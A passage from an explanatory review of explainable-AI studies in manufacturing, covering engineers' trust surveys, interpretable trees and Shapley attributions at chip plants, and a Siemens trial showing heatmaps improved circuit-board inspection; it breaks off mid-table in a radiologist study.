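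If two engineers are alike on the other factors but one's trust in the promoters is a standard deviation higher, the model predicts that this engineer's trust in the AI will be about half a standard deviation higher. Gender, age, education and job grade explained only 2.9% of the differences in trust in the AI between engineers. Adding the four factors raised this to 45.3%. Multiplying each coefficient by the factor's correlation with trust in the AI gives a rough breakdown of that 45.3%, with about three quarters going to trust in the promoters, a fifth to management commitment and most of the small remainder to authoritarian leadership.

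Engineers' confidence that they could use the system properly made no difference to their trust in the AI by itself, but confident engineers' trust depended more on management commitment and on the promoters. Li and colleagues suggest that confident users see more benefit for the company and fewer difficulties for themselves.

Li and colleagues are not cautious enough about their result for authoritarian leadership. They advise managers that groups with an authoritarian culture have an advantage in using AI. Yet they also suggest that an authoritarian leader may tell subordinates to trust the system, and that subordinates will then always express trust, whatever they think of it. The company's technical management department helped to run the survey, which gave engineers another reason to answer politely. Obedience can also turn into over-reliance, as when an engineer stops a healthy compressor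 on a false alarm because the boss likes the new system.

### One imagined system and one real one

The survey is in many respects more realistic than the experiment, but it did not directly measure the effect of opacity. All 180 engineers worked with the same system, and Li and colleagues did not examine how its explanations, if any, affected them. The survey started from the assumption that workers struggle to trust black boxes, and its design could not have contradicted that assumption.

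The average trust rating was 5.5 out of 7, which is high for a newly introduced deep-learning model. The explained forecast in the experiment was rated about the same, although the scales differ, and it is easier to agree to "seriously consider" a diagnosis than to trust a system completely. Apart from politeness, the engineers may not have seemed to mind the opacity much because they could check the machine, while a sales executive has to wait a week to learn whether a forecast was right. They also knew the people behind the system, which may have helped. Participants in the experiment had only a paragraph of text, so they had few cues besides the explanation. In a plant with a trusted promoter and alarms that engineers can check, an explanation might raise trust by much less than 1.5 points.

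The survey cannot establish cause. Engineers may trust the alarm because they trust its promoters, as Li and colleagues argue, or they may think better of the promoters after the alarm catches a failing pump. Engineers who feel good about the company in general may also rate both highly. Both studies also measure first impressions, and Li and colleagues warn that trust will probably depend more on users' own experience as they learn how often the system is right.

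A German study falls somewhere between the two. In *The effect of transparency and trust on intelligent system acceptance*, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2022) asked people to imagine a plant that makes window and door handles, where sensors monitor the bearings in the conveyor belts. The AI system recommends stopping a belt at once, although the bearings look fine and the recommendation contradicts the technician's experience. A wrong decision either way is expensive. The team used 160 of the 240 completed questionnaires. More than a third of those 160 respondents had no experience in industrial maintenance.

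People who found the system more transparent believed more strongly in its ability (a coefficient of 0.61), and people who believed in its ability were more inclined to trust it (0.65). Transparency had no significant direct effect on trust. Trust had no significant direct effect on the intention to use the system, but it affected the two main factors behind that intention, which were a favourable attitude to the system (0.35) and the performance people expected from it (0.31).

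This suggests that an explanation works largely by convincing people that the system is competent. That fits the Chinese experiment, where the gain in trust came more from a sense of opportunity than from reduced threat. However, Wanner and colleagues showed everyone the same dashboard, which ten maintenance practitioners had rated the best explained of four. Their figures therefore compare people who found the same screen more or less clear, and, as with the survey, it is hard to tell cause from effect.

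### Do people find the "readable" models readable?

All this assumes that people can tell a readable model from an opaque one. Textbook rankings put linear regression first for readability, followed by decision trees, support vector machines (which separate two groups by the widest margin they can find), ensembles of trees and deep neural networks. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, point out that these rankings come from theory, with little evidence from users.

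They trained all five types of model on two medical tasks, predicting heart disease from a table of 303 patients and finding tumours in brain scans. Then 201 people, recruited as medical students, rated how well each model's natural form of explanation accounted for its predictions. The participants didn't see how accurate the models were.

| Model, from most to least readable in theory | Median rating, heart (1–7) | Median rating, brain (1–7) | Accuracy, heart | Accuracy, brain |
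|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 | 63% | 44% |
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 | 74% | 58% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 | 82% | 66% |
| Random forest (100 trees) | 5 | 4 | 78% | 66% |
| Deep neural network | 2 | 2 | 84% | 89% |

The ratings match the theory only for the deep network, which came last both times. Linear regression, supposedly the easiest to read, scored about the same as the support vector machine and below the forest of 100 trees. Herm and colleagues describe three groups instead of a smooth curve, with tree-based models rated high, weight-based models in the middle and deep networks low. A statistician can interpret a list of weights, but it apparently explained little to these students, whereas a tree resembles the way people reason through a decision.

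The random forest scored well partly because participants did not see all of its trees. Herm and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a forest made ensembles look more explainable than they are. Boosted-tree models of the kind common in factories would probably benefit in the same way. An engineer who sees one tree out of 500 may feel well informed despite having seen only a tiny part of the calculation.

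In a second experiment, 98 people rated explanations of the deep network's decisions on brain scans. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 3 for a picture of the areas the model generally relies on, and 6 for a picture highlighting the relevant area in that particular scan. Showing similar scans with the model's decisions on them also scored 6. People preferred explanations of the particular case, which would suit an inspector who has to judge one casting and doesn't need to understand the whole network.

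These ratings measure how good an explanation seems, so a clear picture can earn a 6 and still misrepresent the model. *I DON'T GET IT, BUT IT SEEMS VALID!* (Herm, Wanner and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that tested what 165 participants had retained and whether they could apply it, in scenarios with different stakes. A model with an added explanation did well on both comprehension and problem-solving compared with the other models. This is some evidence that perceived understanding partly reflects actual understanding, but we need a test on the job, such as the one at a Siemens factory, to learn whether explanations improve inspection work.

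### Fairness and previous experience

Workers may also fully understand a system and still object to it. SEISMEC, an EU-funded project on human-centred technology in industry, has begun to study this. Its *Why trust in Workplace AI cannot be built on performance alone* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that recommends who does which job. Even if its calculations are accurate, employees can still ask whether the result is fair, how the system reached it and whether they can challenge it.

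Siobhán O'Neill, Padraigh Jarvis and Ken Brown of University College Cork propose that fairness is a foundation for trust, and that trust also depends on workers' past experience and on the organisation that introduces the system. In their framework, understanding lets workers judge a recommendation and its limits instead of accepting it automatically. The framework is plausible, and its emphasis on the organisation is consistent with the petrochemical survey, but the researchers have not yet tested the relationships between its parts.

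SEISMEC's *Before introducing AI at work, find out what workers really think* (2026) describes a plan for a survey that workers help to design. Employees answer the same questions before or as a new technology arrives, and again towards the end of the project. The topics include trust, fairness, job quality and participation. The researchers also use interviews, focus groups and workplace observation. No results are available yet.

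Both Chinese studies measured people only once, so following the same workers over time would improve on them. The effect of opacity would still be hard to isolate, because the pilot companies also train workers and involve them while introducing the technology, and any of these could explain a rise in trust. A pilot could isolate the effect by giving one shift alarms with reasons and another shift the same alarms without reasons, then recording which alarms each shift acts on.

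## Chip factories that made their models readable to engineers

Ratings of trust do not measure what people do with a model's output. Researchers reported what process engineers at two chip factories did after they saw the reasons for a model's predictions. At one plant, an engineer tightened the settings that a decision tree identified. At the other, a group sent wafers, the thin slices of silicon on which many chips are built at once, through different machines. Engineers at both plants wanted to know why wafers went wrong so that they could fix the process, and a prediction alone would not have told them.

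### A decision tree for the etching line

A large chip manufacturer needed to know how much metal its etching process had removed from each wafer. The instruments that measure this precisely cost millions of dollars and slow production, so the plant wanted a model to estimate it from readings it already had. *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team at IBM built one from the records of 100,023 wafers. Each wafer had 5,104 readings, such as acid concentrations, gas flows, pressures and the time since the last cleaning. The model had to sort wafers into three classes: too little metal removed, within specification, or too much. The team trained it on the first 70% of the wafers and tested it on the most recent 30%, because a plant uses such a model on future wafers.

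A neural network with five hidden layers classified 91.2% of the later wafers correctly, compared with 74.3% for an ordinary decision tree. The plant's engineer was more familiar and comfortable with decision trees, so the team looked for a way to use the network to train a more accurate one.

Their method, ProfWeight, starts from the idea that a small tree cannot learn everything and should not waste its few questions on hopeless cases. Dhurandhar and colleagues compare the network to a teacher who tells a weaker student which parts of the syllabus to skip. The steps are:

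1. Train the neural network on the plant's records and freeze it.
2. Attach a "probe" to each layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the wafer's class from that layer's numbers alone.
3. Train an ordinary tree and note its error rate. Keep only the probes that make no more errors than the tree.
4. For each wafer, look up how much confidence each remaining probe gave to the wafer's true class. The average is the wafer's weight.
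5. Train the tree again, counting each wafer according to its weight.

Suppose three probes remain (the figures are invented). For one wafer they give the true class 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so its weight is 0.9. For another they give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, so its weight is 0.3. Now suppose a leaf of the tree contains four wafers within specification, each with a weight of 0.9, and six that lost too much metal, each with a weight of 0.3. An ordinary tree would label the leaf "too much" because six wafers outnumber four. The retrained tree uses the total weights instead and labels it "within specification", because 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 is more than 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The weights also affect which questions are used to split the wafers.

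This can improve the tree because a low weight means that even a much more powerful model can hardly predict the wafer's class from the readings, so the label is close to random for the tree.

| Model | Accuracy on the latest wafers |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.2% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 74.3% |
| Tree trained to imitate the network's outputs | 75.6% |
| Tree weighted by the network's final confidence only | 77.1% |
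| Tree weighted by ProfWeight | 87.3% |

Weights based on the final confidence alone helped little because an accurate network is almost certain about nearly every wafer by its last layer. The weights are then all close to 1, which is almost the same as using no weights. The earlier layers better distinguish easy wafers from hard ones.

ProfWeight halved the tree's errors, from 25.7% of wafers to 12.7%, so the "roughly 13%" improvement in the paper's abstract means 13 percentage points. The tree still misclassified about 1,200 more of the 30,000 test wafers than the network did. Wafers with a rare fault may also seem too hard to classify, so the tree may learn to ignore the ones an engineer most needs to understand. Overall accuracy would hardly reveal this.

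Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2022) write in *AI Explainability 360* that the IBM team reported the tree's most influential readings to the engineer, who began to keep some of them within tighter limits, including certain pressures, certain acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning. The number of wafers within specification then rose by 1.3%. Arya and colleagues note that a 1% rise in yield can be worth billions of dollars in this industry. They mention no comparison group, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the rise.

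The tree makes the predictions itself, so it avoids Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models afterwards. However, the case only modestly supports the claim that opacity puts people off. The engineer's preference was partly habit. The engineers also had a practical reason to want a tree, since a network that labels a wafer "too much metal removed" doesn't show them which of 5,104 readings to look at.

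### Low yields at a power-chip plant

The other case includes a controlled test on the production line. For *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) worked with Hitachi ABB Power Grids, now Hitachi Energy, at its plant in Lenzburg, Switzerland, which makes high-power chips for uses such as transport and power transmission. Wafers go through 200 processes in batches of 25. The plant then cuts each wafer into 62 transistor chips and tests them. The yield is the share that pass.

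The company supplied records of 1,197 batches (about 1.8 million chips), with 3,614 readings or other production parameters for each batch. To keep its actual yields secret, it rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. The average batch scored 82.1, and about one in ten scored below 65, which the company considers poor.

Comparing each reading with yield separately revealed little. Only one of the 3,614 had a correlation above 0.25, possibly because some faults appear only under a combination of conditions, such as when a batch goes through a particular machine at one step and another particular machine at a later step.

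Senoner and colleagues therefore trained a gradient boosting model, which can pick up such combinations, on 957 batches and tested it on the other 240. Its predictions missed the actual yield by 6.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 for the best linear models and 9.1 for always guessing the average. A single decision tree, which is far easier to read, missed by only 6.7, but its rules suggested that one of the etching machines did no harm. A later test on the line showed that this machine ruined many chips.

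### Shapley values for two inputs

Nobody can read a boosted model directly, so the researchers explained its predictions with Shapley values. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed these in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earn together. In a model, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the gap between one prediction and the average prediction.

Take an invented model that predicts yield from temperature and pressure. Both readings are high for the batch in question. The software works out what the model would predict if it had only some of the readings, filling in the rest from past batches:

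| Readings the model has | Predicted yield |
|---|---|
| Neither | 90% |
| High temperature only | 88% |
| High pressure only | 86% |
| Both | 70% |

Alone, the high temperature costs 2 points and the high pressure 4, but together they cost 20. The other 14 points come from the interaction, and it isn't obvious which input should take the blame for them. Shapley's solution is to add the inputs in every possible order and average the change that each one makes:

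| Order | Change from temperature | Change from pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then pressure | 90 to 88: −2 | 88 to 70: −18 |
| Pressure, then temperature | 86 to 70: −16 | 90 to 86: −4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −9 | −11 |

The two values add up to the full 20 points. Each input takes its own effect plus half of the interaction. For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(S and j) − f(S) ]

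Here φⱼ is the value of input j, N is the number of inputs, S is any set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f is the prediction from the listed inputs alone. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With two inputs it is always 1/2, as in the table.

The values always add up exactly to the prediction, whereas those from LIME, the method in the demand-forecasting assistant, leave a small remainder. Calculating the values directly would mean going through 2³⁶¹⁴ possible sets of the 3,614 inputs. A shortcut for tree models avoids this, and explaining every training batch took about a second on an ordinary office computer.

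### From 3,614 parameters to two machines

Each parameter now had a value, in points of yield, for every batch. The researchers ignored the plus and minus signs, averaged each parameter's values over all the batches, and added up the averages for each process. The total estimates how much a process contributes to the differences between batches. It was negligible for 159 of the 200 processes. An implantation step, which introduces impurities into the silicon, had the highest total, 4.18, followed by an etching step with 2.30. Because the line was busy and tests are expensive, the company agreed to try only two changes, so the ranking was used to choose where to make them.

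The engineers supplied the possible changes. Nobody could adjust the readings at these two steps directly, because they were measurements and not controls. The engineers suggested that the readings might depend on which machine had handled the batch. The plant could use any of three machines for the implantation step and any of four for the etching step, so the researchers averaged the Shapley values for each machine:

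| Step | Machine | Average effect on predicted yield |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation | QI613 | −13.4 |
| Implantation | QI614 | −11.4 |
| Implantation | QI615 | +2.4 |
| Etching | QP211 | −0.9 |
| Etching | QP212 | +1.6 |
| Etching | QP232 | −12.5 |
| Etching | QP233 | −13.5 |

The resulting advice was to send this product through QI615 and QP212 and to use the other machines for steps where they did no harm. The company confirmed that this would not create a bottleneck. Among the 240 batches held out from training, those that had taken this route scored 22.7 points higher than the rest, but those batches may have differed in other ways.

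To find out, the company made a new batch of 24 wafers and split it into four groups of six. All the wafers went through identical machines except at the two steps in question:

| Group | Implantation | Etching | Rescaled yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | QI613 | QP233 | 38.2 |
| 2 | QI615 | QP233 | 50.6 |
| 3 | QI613 | QP212 | 85.7 |
| 4 | QI615 | QP212 | 86.0 |

Changing the etching machine alone raised the yield by 47.5 points. Changing the implantation machine alone raised it by 12.4 points, but that change added only 0.3 points when the better etching machine was already in use. The gains overlap because one machine cannot save a chip that another has already ruined.

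The test also showed that the explanation led the engineers to the right machines but gave badly wrong estimates of how much each one mattered. Applying Shapley's calculation to the four measured yields, with group 4 as the starting point, attributes about 41 points of the loss to the bad etching machine and 6 to the bad implantation machine. The model's averages had implied about 15 and 16. Senoner and colleagues point out that the worst implantation machines had handled more batches than the worst etching machines, which pushed the implantation step up the ranking. This doesn't explain the gap between 15 points and 41, although some of it may be chance, since each group had six wafers.

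The study's main result is a 21.7% reduction in yield loss, calculated by comparing group 4 with the average batch in the records. This is a fairer measure of the benefit to the plant than a comparison with group 1, which went through the machines with the worst scores. On the rescaled figures, the loss fell from 17.9 points to 14.0, about the same reduction. But the standard deviation between batches is 12.3, so a gap of 3.9 points between six wafers and the average is weak evidence, and the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. The gap of 47.8 points between groups 1 and 4 is much better evidence that the machines were at fault.

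Once the company's experts saw the results, they could suggest physical causes. The two poor implantation machines tended to shed particles that made chips fail. One type of etching machine had a loading mechanism that scratched each wafer in four places.

The company then made the method part of its quality management and applied it to another chip, whose low yield was unexplained. The model identified two etching processes that the company's standard tools, correlation analysis and expert knowledge, had missed. After engineers made a change at each, yield loss in July and August 2020 was 51.3% lower than from February to June. *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, published by the ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's federal institutes of technology, attributes a cut of over 50% in defective products to an experiment. The figure appears to come from this before-and-after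 comparison, which had no control group.

### Does a Shapley value identify a cause?

A Shapley value describes how a model uses an input, and the model has learned only which readings went with low yields in the past. Suppose operators raise the pressure whenever a batch arrives contaminated, and the plant does not record contamination. The model will learn that high pressure goes with low yield, and the Shapley values will attribute the low yield to the pressure. An engineer who then lowered the pressure would reduce the yield further.

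Senoner and colleagues accept this limit. They treat the values as suggestions for engineers, who can look for a plausible physical cause, and they say that only an experiment can show whether a change works. They add that the method can't detect a problem that never varies. If an oven has always run too hot, the records contain no cooler batches for comparison.

In *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025) worked with LG Electronics on data from an injection-moulding line that makes parts for car windscreens. They trained two boosted-tree models, used Shapley values to find the most influential of 16 settings, and calculated a recommended range for each. They report that the defect rate fell from 1.00% to 0.21% with one model and 0.13% with the other, but they did not test this with an experiment.

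Hong and colleagues selected past parts whose settings happened to fall within the recommended ranges, without changing the settings on any machine. The 0.21% figure comes from 971 of about 4,000 parts, and two of the 971 were defective. These settings may prevent defects, but the 971 parts may also have come mostly from a good week, a fresh mould or a better lot of plastic. The two figures are also the best results from several versions of the ranges, some of which gave 0.88%. The ranges are a good starting point for a test like the one in Lenzburg, but these results do not show that the defect rate fell.

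One reply to the causal objection is to build knowledge of causes into the calculation. According to *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), standard Shapley values match people's intuition when inputs are independent, but can mislead when one input affects another. In a sealed chamber, for instance, a higher temperature raises the pressure. The causal version uses a diagram of which inputs affect which, and calculates what would happen if someone set the temperature rather than just observed it. It can separate the direct effect of temperature on yield from its indirect effect through pressure. Someone has to supply the diagram, though it can be incomplete, and process engineers often could because they know the physics and the order of the steps.

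When nobody knows the causal diagram, software can try to learn it from data. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) combines a learned diagram with Shapley values. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true cause, the method could identify the wrong variable, particularly when the disturbance was smaller than the normal noise in the readings.

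### Methods that follow the wafer's route

In *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025), another IBM team, point out several problems with using Shapley values in chip making. The standard calculation ignores the order of the processes, so it averages over every combination of inputs, including routes that no wafer could take, such as one that forms a pattern without etching. It also measures contributions against an arbitrary baseline, usually the average of all wafers, although wafers from the same production lot resemble each other more than they resemble the average.

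Shapley values don't reflect how far a reading is from normal. Two readings may get the same value although one is within its usual range and the other is higher than the plant has ever recorded. An engineer looking for a fault would want to check the extreme reading first. The values also don't explain the model's mistakes. If the model predicts a yield of 70% and the batch comes out at 55%, the values divide up the fall from 90% to 70% and leave out the last 15 points. Miyaguchi and colleagues add that most chip researchers use Shapley software without examining its assumptions.

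Their own method, Trajectory Shapley Attribution, uses only combinations of steps that start at the first and skip none, which makes the calculation much simpler. A step's value is the prediction with all readings up to and including that step, minus the prediction with only the earlier readings. In the earlier example, if the temperature step comes before the pressure step, temperature gets 88 − 90 = −2 and pressure gets 70 − 88 = −18, compared with standard values of −9 and −11.

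The new values help an engineer trace a fault by showing where along the route the predicted yield dropped, but they do not show which step is easier to fix. The same model predicts that a normal temperature would have raised the yield to 86%, while a normal pressure would have raised it to 88%. An engineer who looked only at the −2 might overlook the temperature.

The method replaces the arbitrary starting point by filling in missing readings from wafers in the same lot, giving more weight to those that shared more steps. Readings are missing because plants measure only a sample of wafers at each step. A test at a research plant in Albany, New York, covered 572 wafers and 23,498 different measurements, and the average wafer was missing 94% of them. About half the wafers had a particular defect. A simple model caught 80% of these with the missing readings filled in this way and 75% without.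 For one wafer, the predicted risk of a defect rose so early that the plant could perhaps have stopped processing it months before the final check.

The same group also developed a method that needs only a record of the route, such as the machine, recipe and time of each step. *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues, 2025) scores each step by comparing a prediction for the route up to and including that step with one for the route that stops just before it. Idé and Miyaguchi (2025) point out in *Cross-Process Defect Attribution Using Potential Loss Analysis* that leaving out the later steps amounts to setting their numbers to zero, which is again an arbitrary starting point.

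The software compares the best outcome a wafer could still reach before and after each step. For example, if that outcome is 2 defects per square centimetre after step 40 and 5 after step 41 (invented figures), step 41 scores 3, regardless of what happens later. No step can have a negative score, because the best outcome before a step already assumes that the step and everything after it go well. The software estimates the best outcomes from past routes with the Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning a sequence of decisions.

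On 787 wafers from the Albany plant, the new method's predictions correlated at 0.87 with actual defect density, compared with 0.61 for a simple version of the earlier method. The earlier method also reached 0.87 once the team gave it more data and a better prediction model, so the difference does not show that the new scores are better. The stronger evidence for both methods is that sudden rises in their scores matched unusually long waits at certain machines. The engineers already suspected one of these waits of causing the defect. Neither paper reports a trial in which the plant shortened the waits, so this evidence is weaker than the test in Lenzburg.

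Researchers have also begun to put explanations into words. *WaferSAGE* (2026) trains a language model to name possible causes and the type of equipment responsible from a map of the defects on a wafer. To grade an answer, the software checks it for terms drawn from a written analysis of the same map. A high grade therefore means the answer agrees with that analysis, which may be wrong about the cause. Technicians would find an explanation in plain language easier to follow than a list of Shapley values, but also easier to believe without checking.

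### Why engineers could act on the explanations

Engineers in both plants changed the process because of an explanation, but neither study shows that they would have refused to act without one. Senoner and colleagues think manufacturers are unlikely to act on a model's output if nobody can explain it, but they did not test this. The question matters little in their project, because the explanation was the useful part of the output, and a predicted score for the next batch would not have led anyone to a scratched wafer.

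The engineers in Lenzburg also risked little by taking the model's advice seriously. If it had identified the wrong machines, the company would have found out from a test on 24 wafers. The company adopted the method only after that test, and the results from its own line addressed the financial doubts reported in the 2019 expert survey.

Both models were also used outside the daily work of the line. Engineers consulted them and changed a route or tightened a limit, and the operators then followed the new instructions, so nobody on a shift had to decide whether to believe a prediction. An operator or inspector who works alongside a model has to make that decision all day, often within a few seconds per part, and usually without the authority to change the process or the time to run a test. If the explanation is wrong, they may not be able to find out before they act on it.

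Explanations can also attribute problems to workers. Mehdiyev and Fettke (2020), in *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing*, built a model that predicts whether a part will pass inspection, using partly artificial data based on a medium-sized toolmaker. The model gave one part a 14% chance of passing, compared with an average of 47%. In the Shapley values, the equipment's poor overall effectiveness accounted for most of the drop, followed by the employee's low productivity. A production planner might find that useful, but the employee could reasonably see it as surveillance, and a clearer explanation would only make the blame more obvious. Mehdiyev and Fettke had not yet tested the system with real users.

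## Inspectors at a Siemens factory, with and without heatmaps

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps people who have to judge a model's output within seconds. They ran the trial in the summer of 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, where workers check printed circuit boards for missing, wrong or faulty components. The team included all three researchers behind the Lenzburg chip study.

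Fifty-six people took part, the entire available workforce of one shift. They were production staff, quality engineers and team leaders, and all of them knew the products. Each judged photographs of 200 boards, 28 of them defective, in random order and clicked "approve" or "reject". Everyone could see a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Each had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board.

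### A score and a heatmap from photographs of good boards

The team gave the AI 200 other photographs, all of faultless boards, and it rated each new board by how closely the board resembled them. This method, called anomaly detection, suits factories because defects are rare and new kinds keep appearing.

Comparing two photographs pixel by pixel would penalise every small change in lighting. The team used a standard measure, the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of the two pictures by their brightness, contrast and pattern. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the formula for a patch a on a good board and the matching patch b on a new one is:

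similarity = [2 mₐ m_b / (mₐ² + m_b²)] × [2 c / (sₐ² + s_b²)]

Here m is a patch's average brightness, s is the standard deviation of its brightness, and c is the covariance, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. Identical patches score 1. In an invented example, a patch with a component on it has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. On a new board without the component, the same patch has an average of 60, a standard deviation of 5 and a covariance of 10 with the good one. The first factor is 12,000 / 13,600 = 0.88 and the second is 20 / 425 = 0.05, so the similarity is about 0.04.

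The team averaged the patch scores to get one score for the whole photograph, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 100. An inspector who sees only this score doesn't know which patches to check. If 30 of 1,000 patches score 0.04 and the rest score 1, for example, the average before rescaling is 0.97.

The software lays a heatmap over the photograph of the board. It colours each pixel by how much it differs from the same spot on faultless boards, from blue for a small difference to yellow, orange and red for a large one. If a capacitor is missing, for example, the inspector sees a mostly blue board with a red patch where the capacitor should be.

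In a deep neural network, by contrast, the layers produce coarse maps of where they have detected certain patterns in the picture. Once the network has produced its output, Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, weights each map from a late layer by how strongly a small change in it would alter that output, then adds the maps together. The resulting heatmap is an estimate of which parts of the picture affected the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the usual practice in industry as training the strongest available classifier, attaching an explanation method and displaying its heatmap, with little or no proof that the map reflects the model's reasoning.

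Rudin's objection to explaining models afterwards applies much less to the heatmaps in Zug, because the score and the colours both measure distance from good boards. The AI was also less of a black box than the label suggests. It did not have millions of learned weights, and the score was opaque to half of the workers mainly because their screen did not show the comparison behind it. The trial is therefore a clean test of giving or withholding reasons, but weaker evidence about explaining a deep network.

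### Errors per 200 boards

An inspector who approved every board would be right 86% of the time, since 172 of the 200 were good, and would find no defects at all. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on good and defective boards:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (good boards approved / 172 + defective boards rejected / 28)

Approving every board scores 50%. The AI alone, with a cut-off of 90, approved 169 of the good boards and rejected 26 of the defective ones, scoring 95.6%. A missed defect lowers the score by 1.8 points and a wrongly rejected board by 0.3, so a missed defect counts about six times as much. That ratio comes from the mix of boards in the test, not from what each error costs Siemens.

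The error counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Score alone (22 workers) | Score and heatmap (26 workers) | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per board | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | – |
| Defects missed, of 28 | About 5 | About 2 | 2 |
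| Good boards rejected, of 172 | About 8 | About 1 | 3 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. The difference in time was not statistically significant. Workers with heatmaps also varied less from one another, which matters to a plant that wants the same standard on every shift.

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI. They made about 13 errors on average, but would have made five if they had rejected every board that scored below 90. The AI was right on 195 boards, and these workers went against it on 6.5% of them, or nearly 13. It was wrong on five boards, and on average they followed it on fewer than one of those, so almost all their errors came from under-reliance. Workers with heatmaps went against a correct output on only about three boards, and 19 of the 26 outperformed the AI.

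Senoner and colleagues also emphasise that heatmaps helped workers to overrule wrong outputs. The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only five photographs. Converted to counts, the percentages are 4 wrong outputs accepted in 130 decisions with the heatmap and 15 in 110 without it. Overruling wrong outputs more often prevented about half an error per worker, while following the AI when it was right prevented about ten.

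The trial also did not record whether inspectors knowingly overruled the AI. The researchers compared each click with the score, so an inspector who never looked at the score and overlooked a missing component counts as having overruled the AI. The errors could come from distrust, inattention or ordinary mistakes at five seconds a board. Telling the workers that the AI was right on 195 of 200 boards might have prevented some of these errors at no cost, but no group in the trial received this information.

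The difference did not show in the questionnaire the workers answered afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 7, workers with heatmaps agreed only slightly more that they could trust the system (5.0 against 4.9). Workers who saw only the score rated the system 4.6 for providing clear explanations, although it had provided none.

### Weak points of the trial

The analysis covers 48 of the 56 workers. Six ran out of time, and Senoner and colleagues report that five of these saw only the score, without the heatmap. The comparison of decision times therefore excludes most of the slowest workers, so the heatmap may have saved more time than the averages suggest.

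The researchers also excluded a worker who approved every board and another, in the heatmap group, whose balanced accuracy was far below the group's average. They had set these exclusion rules in advance, and with all 56 workers included the gain is 8.1 points. But if only the second worker is included again, the gain in defects found drops from 11.0 to 8.6 points and is no longer significant. The drop implies that this worker found about 8 of the 28 defects even with the heatmap, and a plant could not exclude such an inspector from its results.

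Defects were far more common than in normal production, at 14% of the boards. Senoner and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because both groups saw the same boards. That makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the benefit in daily work could be quite different. If one board in 100 were defective and the error rates stayed the same, 10,000 boards would include 100 defects. Inspectors with the score alone would miss 18 of them and reject about 475 good boards, while those with heatmaps would miss 7 and reject about 40. Most of the benefit would then come from rechecking fewer good boards. But the error rates would probably change, since an inspector who has seen only good boards for an hour may look less carefully, or may trust a blue heatmap without checking the board.

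The trial measured how workers used the tool, not whether they accepted it. They took part during paid hours and could ignore the score, but they couldn't switch to inspecting without it. Half an hour of good results is weak evidence on whether the same people would want the system at their station, or would still check the red patches after six months. One of the researchers received funding from Siemens, which the team says had no control over the study.

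The study also had no group without AI, because a single shift had too few workers to fill three groups. The workers had almost 14 years' experience on average and might have done better than 88.6% without a score, in which case the score alone would have distracted them.

### People who had never inspected a board

An online repeat did include such a group. The team recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, gave them the same 200 photographs and analysed the results of 430 participants. The error counts are again calculated from the averages.

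| | No AI | Score alone | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defects found | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Defects missed, of 28 | About 13 | About 9 | About 6 |
| Good boards rejected, of 172 | About 15 | About 6 | About 4 |

These people did much better with only a score than with no AI help. The heatmap added another 6.3 points, but they still did worse than the AI alone. The score probably helped the Siemens workers less because they were more skilled to begin with.

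Senoner and colleagues reason that heatmaps work because an explanation lets experts check the AI against what they know about the product. But in the repeat, people on Mechanical Turk, who presumably knew little about these boards, gained nearly as much as the Siemens workers. A simpler explanation that fits both results is that the heatmap shows people where to look, and anyone can then compare that spot with the picture of a good board. If so, a plain red circle might work as well as a heatmap. Neither experiment tested this with a third group that saw only the circle.

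### Radiologists

In a parallel trial in 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions (abnormal spots, some of them cancers). Seven of the X-rays showed at least one. All of them saw a score from a neural network, and some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
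| Lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
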